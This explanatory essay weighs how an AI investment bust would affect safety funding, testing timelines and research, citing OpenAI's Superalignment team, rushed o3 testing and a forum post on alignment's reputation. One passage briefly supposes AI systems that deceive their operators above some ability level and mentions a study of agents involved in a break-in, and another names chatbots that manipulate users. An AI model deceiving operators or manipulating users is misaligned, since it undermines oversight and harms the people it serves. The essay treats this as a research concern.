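In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune later reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

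Neither Leike nor Fortune's sources blamed a shortage of money. OpenAI's sales and valuation were rising quickly at the time, so the episode is evidence about priorities during a boom, but not about how a lab behaves in a slump. There are reasons to expect a lab to treat safety work either better or worse in a slump.

Slower growth would make a promise like OpenAI's more valuable to safety work, because the pledge was a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023. If a lab's compute triples every year, a fifth of the starting amount is less than 7 per cent of the total after one year and less than 1 per cent after three, whereas it remains a fifth if compute stays flat. A lab might also find it easier to spare chips, because its safety team could use contracted capacity that customers no longer fill, though the staff training the next model will ask for it too.

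The greater danger is that companies will rush safety testing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model for dangerous abilities, while GPT-4's testers had six months. People who spoke to the newspaper attributed the rush to competition.

A lab gains more by hurrying when rivals overtake its models quickly. On OpenRouter, a typical model's revenue share halves within twelve weeks. At that pace, delaying release by four weeks for more testing would cost about a fifth of the model's lifetime revenue, assuming the decline comes from rivals' releases and would happen whether or not the model was on sale. If slower scaling doubled the halving time to 24 weeks, the same delay would cost about 11 per cent. Weak revenue would counteract this effect, because a lab short of cash will find either loss harder to accept.

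A lab that needs sales has little reason to cut safety work that customers pay for, such as stopping an agent from leaking a company's files. It could more easily postpone research on systems that don't exist yet and access for outside testers. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's securities filing understates both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his account, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. It also tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI. He expects the founders to keep control for a long time through a special share, so they would decide whether to cut safety research, and shareholders couldn't easily force them to.

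### Five years instead of three

Suppose the safety field spends $1 billion a year and some ability, such as AI that can do most AI research, is three years away. The field will spend $3 billion before the ability arrives. If slower investment delays it to five years, the field can spend $600 million a year, or 40 per cent less, and still reach $3 billion. In general,

largest cut that leaves the total unchanged = 1 − (old wait ÷ new wait)

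The last two rows of the table use the delays calculated earlier for an Automated Coder that would otherwise arrive in 21 months.

| Wait without the slowdown | Wait with it | Cut in the yearly budget that leaves the total unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 years | 25% |
| 3 years | 5 years | 40% |
| 3 years | 6 years | 50% |
| 21 months | 29 months, if chips already on order still arrive | 28% |
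| 21 months | 40 months, if spending goes flat at once | 48% |

The formula assumes that budgets would otherwise have stayed level, but they have been growing fast. Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026. Suppose the field would have spent $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion over the three years, a total of $7 billion. If a crash stopped the growth but cut no budgets, the field would spend $1 billion a year for five years, so its total spending would fall to $5 billion. To match the original total, its budget would have to keep growing by about 17 per cent a year throughout the five years.

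The formula doesn't work for gifts of shares either. A lab or a government pays its safety staff every year, so a longer wait means more years of pay, but it doesn't add to the fixed number of shares a donor has already set aside. If she planned to give everything away before the ability arrived and her shares fall by 40 per cent, total giving falls by 40 per cent however long the wait. If she gives away a tenth of her remaining shares each year, she will have given 27 per cent of them after three years and 41 per cent after five. If the wait grows from three years to five, a fall of about a third in the share price therefore leaves her total giving unchanged.

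The largest sums that AI safety might receive are in shares, and share prices can fall by much more than a third. That wealth could also fall well before AI development slows. Investors might halve Anthropic's value in a month because of a drop in sales, while chips already on order kept the next training runs close to schedule.

### Why equal totals buy unequal progress

Lower spending doesn't always mean less work. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to ask for more money for compute and competitive salaries, and a bust would lower both costs. A research group might spend $4 million a year on compute and $6 million on staff. If chip rents halve and pay falls by a fifth, the same work costs $6.8 million. If the wait also lengthens from three years to five, the group could do the same total work on about $4.1 million a year, less than half its old budget.

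A shortage of staff to choose grants also limits what donors can achieve. In *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a spring 2026 post, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker says that a new colleague would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money usually goes unspent for another year. By this reasoning, a funder with $1.5 billion to give and enough staff to place $1 billion could lose a third of its money without making fewer grants.

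A commenter on the post wasn't convinced. He named five organisations, including METR, that he thought could each use another $10 million well, and pointed out that another funder moves millions with temporary staff who work for a month or two. The grantmaker answered that some groups want a wider mix of funders, that extra money for others would do too little good to justify the grant, and that others are waiting for someone to review them. The last reason supports the claim about staff. The others suggest that a fall in donations would affect some groups immediately, especially if it came from the smaller donors they were hoping to attract.

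Extra time can help AI safety work even if total spending stays the same. Coefficient Giving thinks organisations need calendar time to hire, plan and grow, so a dollar now is worth more to them than one in two years. A government that wants to regulate AI also needs years to write rules and train inspectors, and doubling its budget won't halve that time. A five-year programme would therefore usually get more of this work done than a three-year programme with the same total budget. The benefit depends on steady funding, because if donors withdraw for two years and then return, groups will have lost staff and will spend part of the extra time replacing them.

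Other safety research needs the newest models. Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in examined what OpenAI's agents had done, and nobody could have carried out the same study a year earlier with weaker agents. If AI systems begin to deceive their operators only above some level of ability, more years of studying weaker systems may teach researchers little about that deception. A slowdown would still help by giving researchers more time with each generation of models before the next replaces it. When a new model arrives every few months, a study can be out of date before researchers finish it.

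Researchers can do some AI safety research without access to the labs' best models. Thinking Machines, an AI lab that releases open-weight models, offers up to $50,000 in credits on its training service for safety research on such models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). One project it suggests is training models in skills that help defenders of computer systems more than attackers. Researchers could continue such projects on rented chips during an investment bust, though the credits depend on the lab surviving.

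### Whether a bust would discredit the field

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a forum post from around the end of 2025, is mainly about the alignment field's reputation. LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. The post begins with signs of a bubble, including poor returns on business investment in AI, no surge of new products, and unprofitable companies whose computing bills keep rising. By "bubble" it means that AI doesn't earn enough to justify the investment, and it accepts that AI could still transform the economy while the leading labs capture little of the value.

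The post then argues that a bubble would mean language models aren't a quick path to AGI, because if they were, there would be no bubble. This contradicts its own explanation of why AI companies might fail to make money, since labs that reached AGI at about the same time could still compete away the profit.

The post expects both good and bad effects on alignment research. Researchers would have more time before AGI, and could use language models as tools. But the public would dismiss talk of AI risk as a sales pitch, because labs had used the idea of dangerously powerful AI to attract investors. Many funders would leave, journalists would lose interest, and talented young people would stay away. The post recommends preparing for this by:

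- connecting present-day harms, such as chatbots that manipulate users, to the general problem of alignment;
- cooperating more with researchers who study those harms already;
- working out in advance how to recognise a real path to AGI;
- criticising companies that misled people about how close AGI was.

The commenter who replied in most detail accepted that there might be a bubble but doubted that it would stop progress. They expected the labs, by around 2031, to train models with up to 400 times the compute of the best models in use when they wrote, and thought a burst bubble might reduce that to about a third. They thought one surviving company would be enough if it had annual revenue of $40 billion to $80 billion. Google or another survivor could hire the failed labs' researchers and take over their half-finished data centres. The post's author replied that models still fail on unfamiliar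 problems, and put the chance of such progress continuing at perhaps 20 per cent.

Since then the evidence has favoured the commenter. By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both earning revenue at a rate within the commenter's range, and models had improved much faster than the post expected. It is still unclear whether those revenues would last through the bust.

Another commenter thought that a slowdown would improve the labs' finances, because each model would stay near the frontier longer and earn more. If so, the labs would be under less pressure to cut safety research. A third objected that Chinese companies could still copy a leading model within six months and sell access at close to the cost of running it. This objection is strongest if progress slows because Western labs run short of money, since Chinese labs with state support might keep advancing.

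The post's warning about reputation doesn't depend on its view of AGI. If price competition ruined the labs' investors while the models kept improving, many people would probably still conclude that the danger had been hype. The field could then lose donors and recruits without gaining much time. If the Automated Coder arrived only eight months late, the rate of safety spending could fall by 28 per cent without reducing the total spent by the time it arrived, but funders who thought the problem had gone away would cut much more.

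Coefficient Giving might resist this better than most funders, because the head of its AI grantmaking thinks most of that work is worth doing even if powerful AI is far away. But the same person cites the labs' revenue growth as one reason to expect powerful AI soon. If a price war stopped that growth, the foundation might think the danger is further off than it is.
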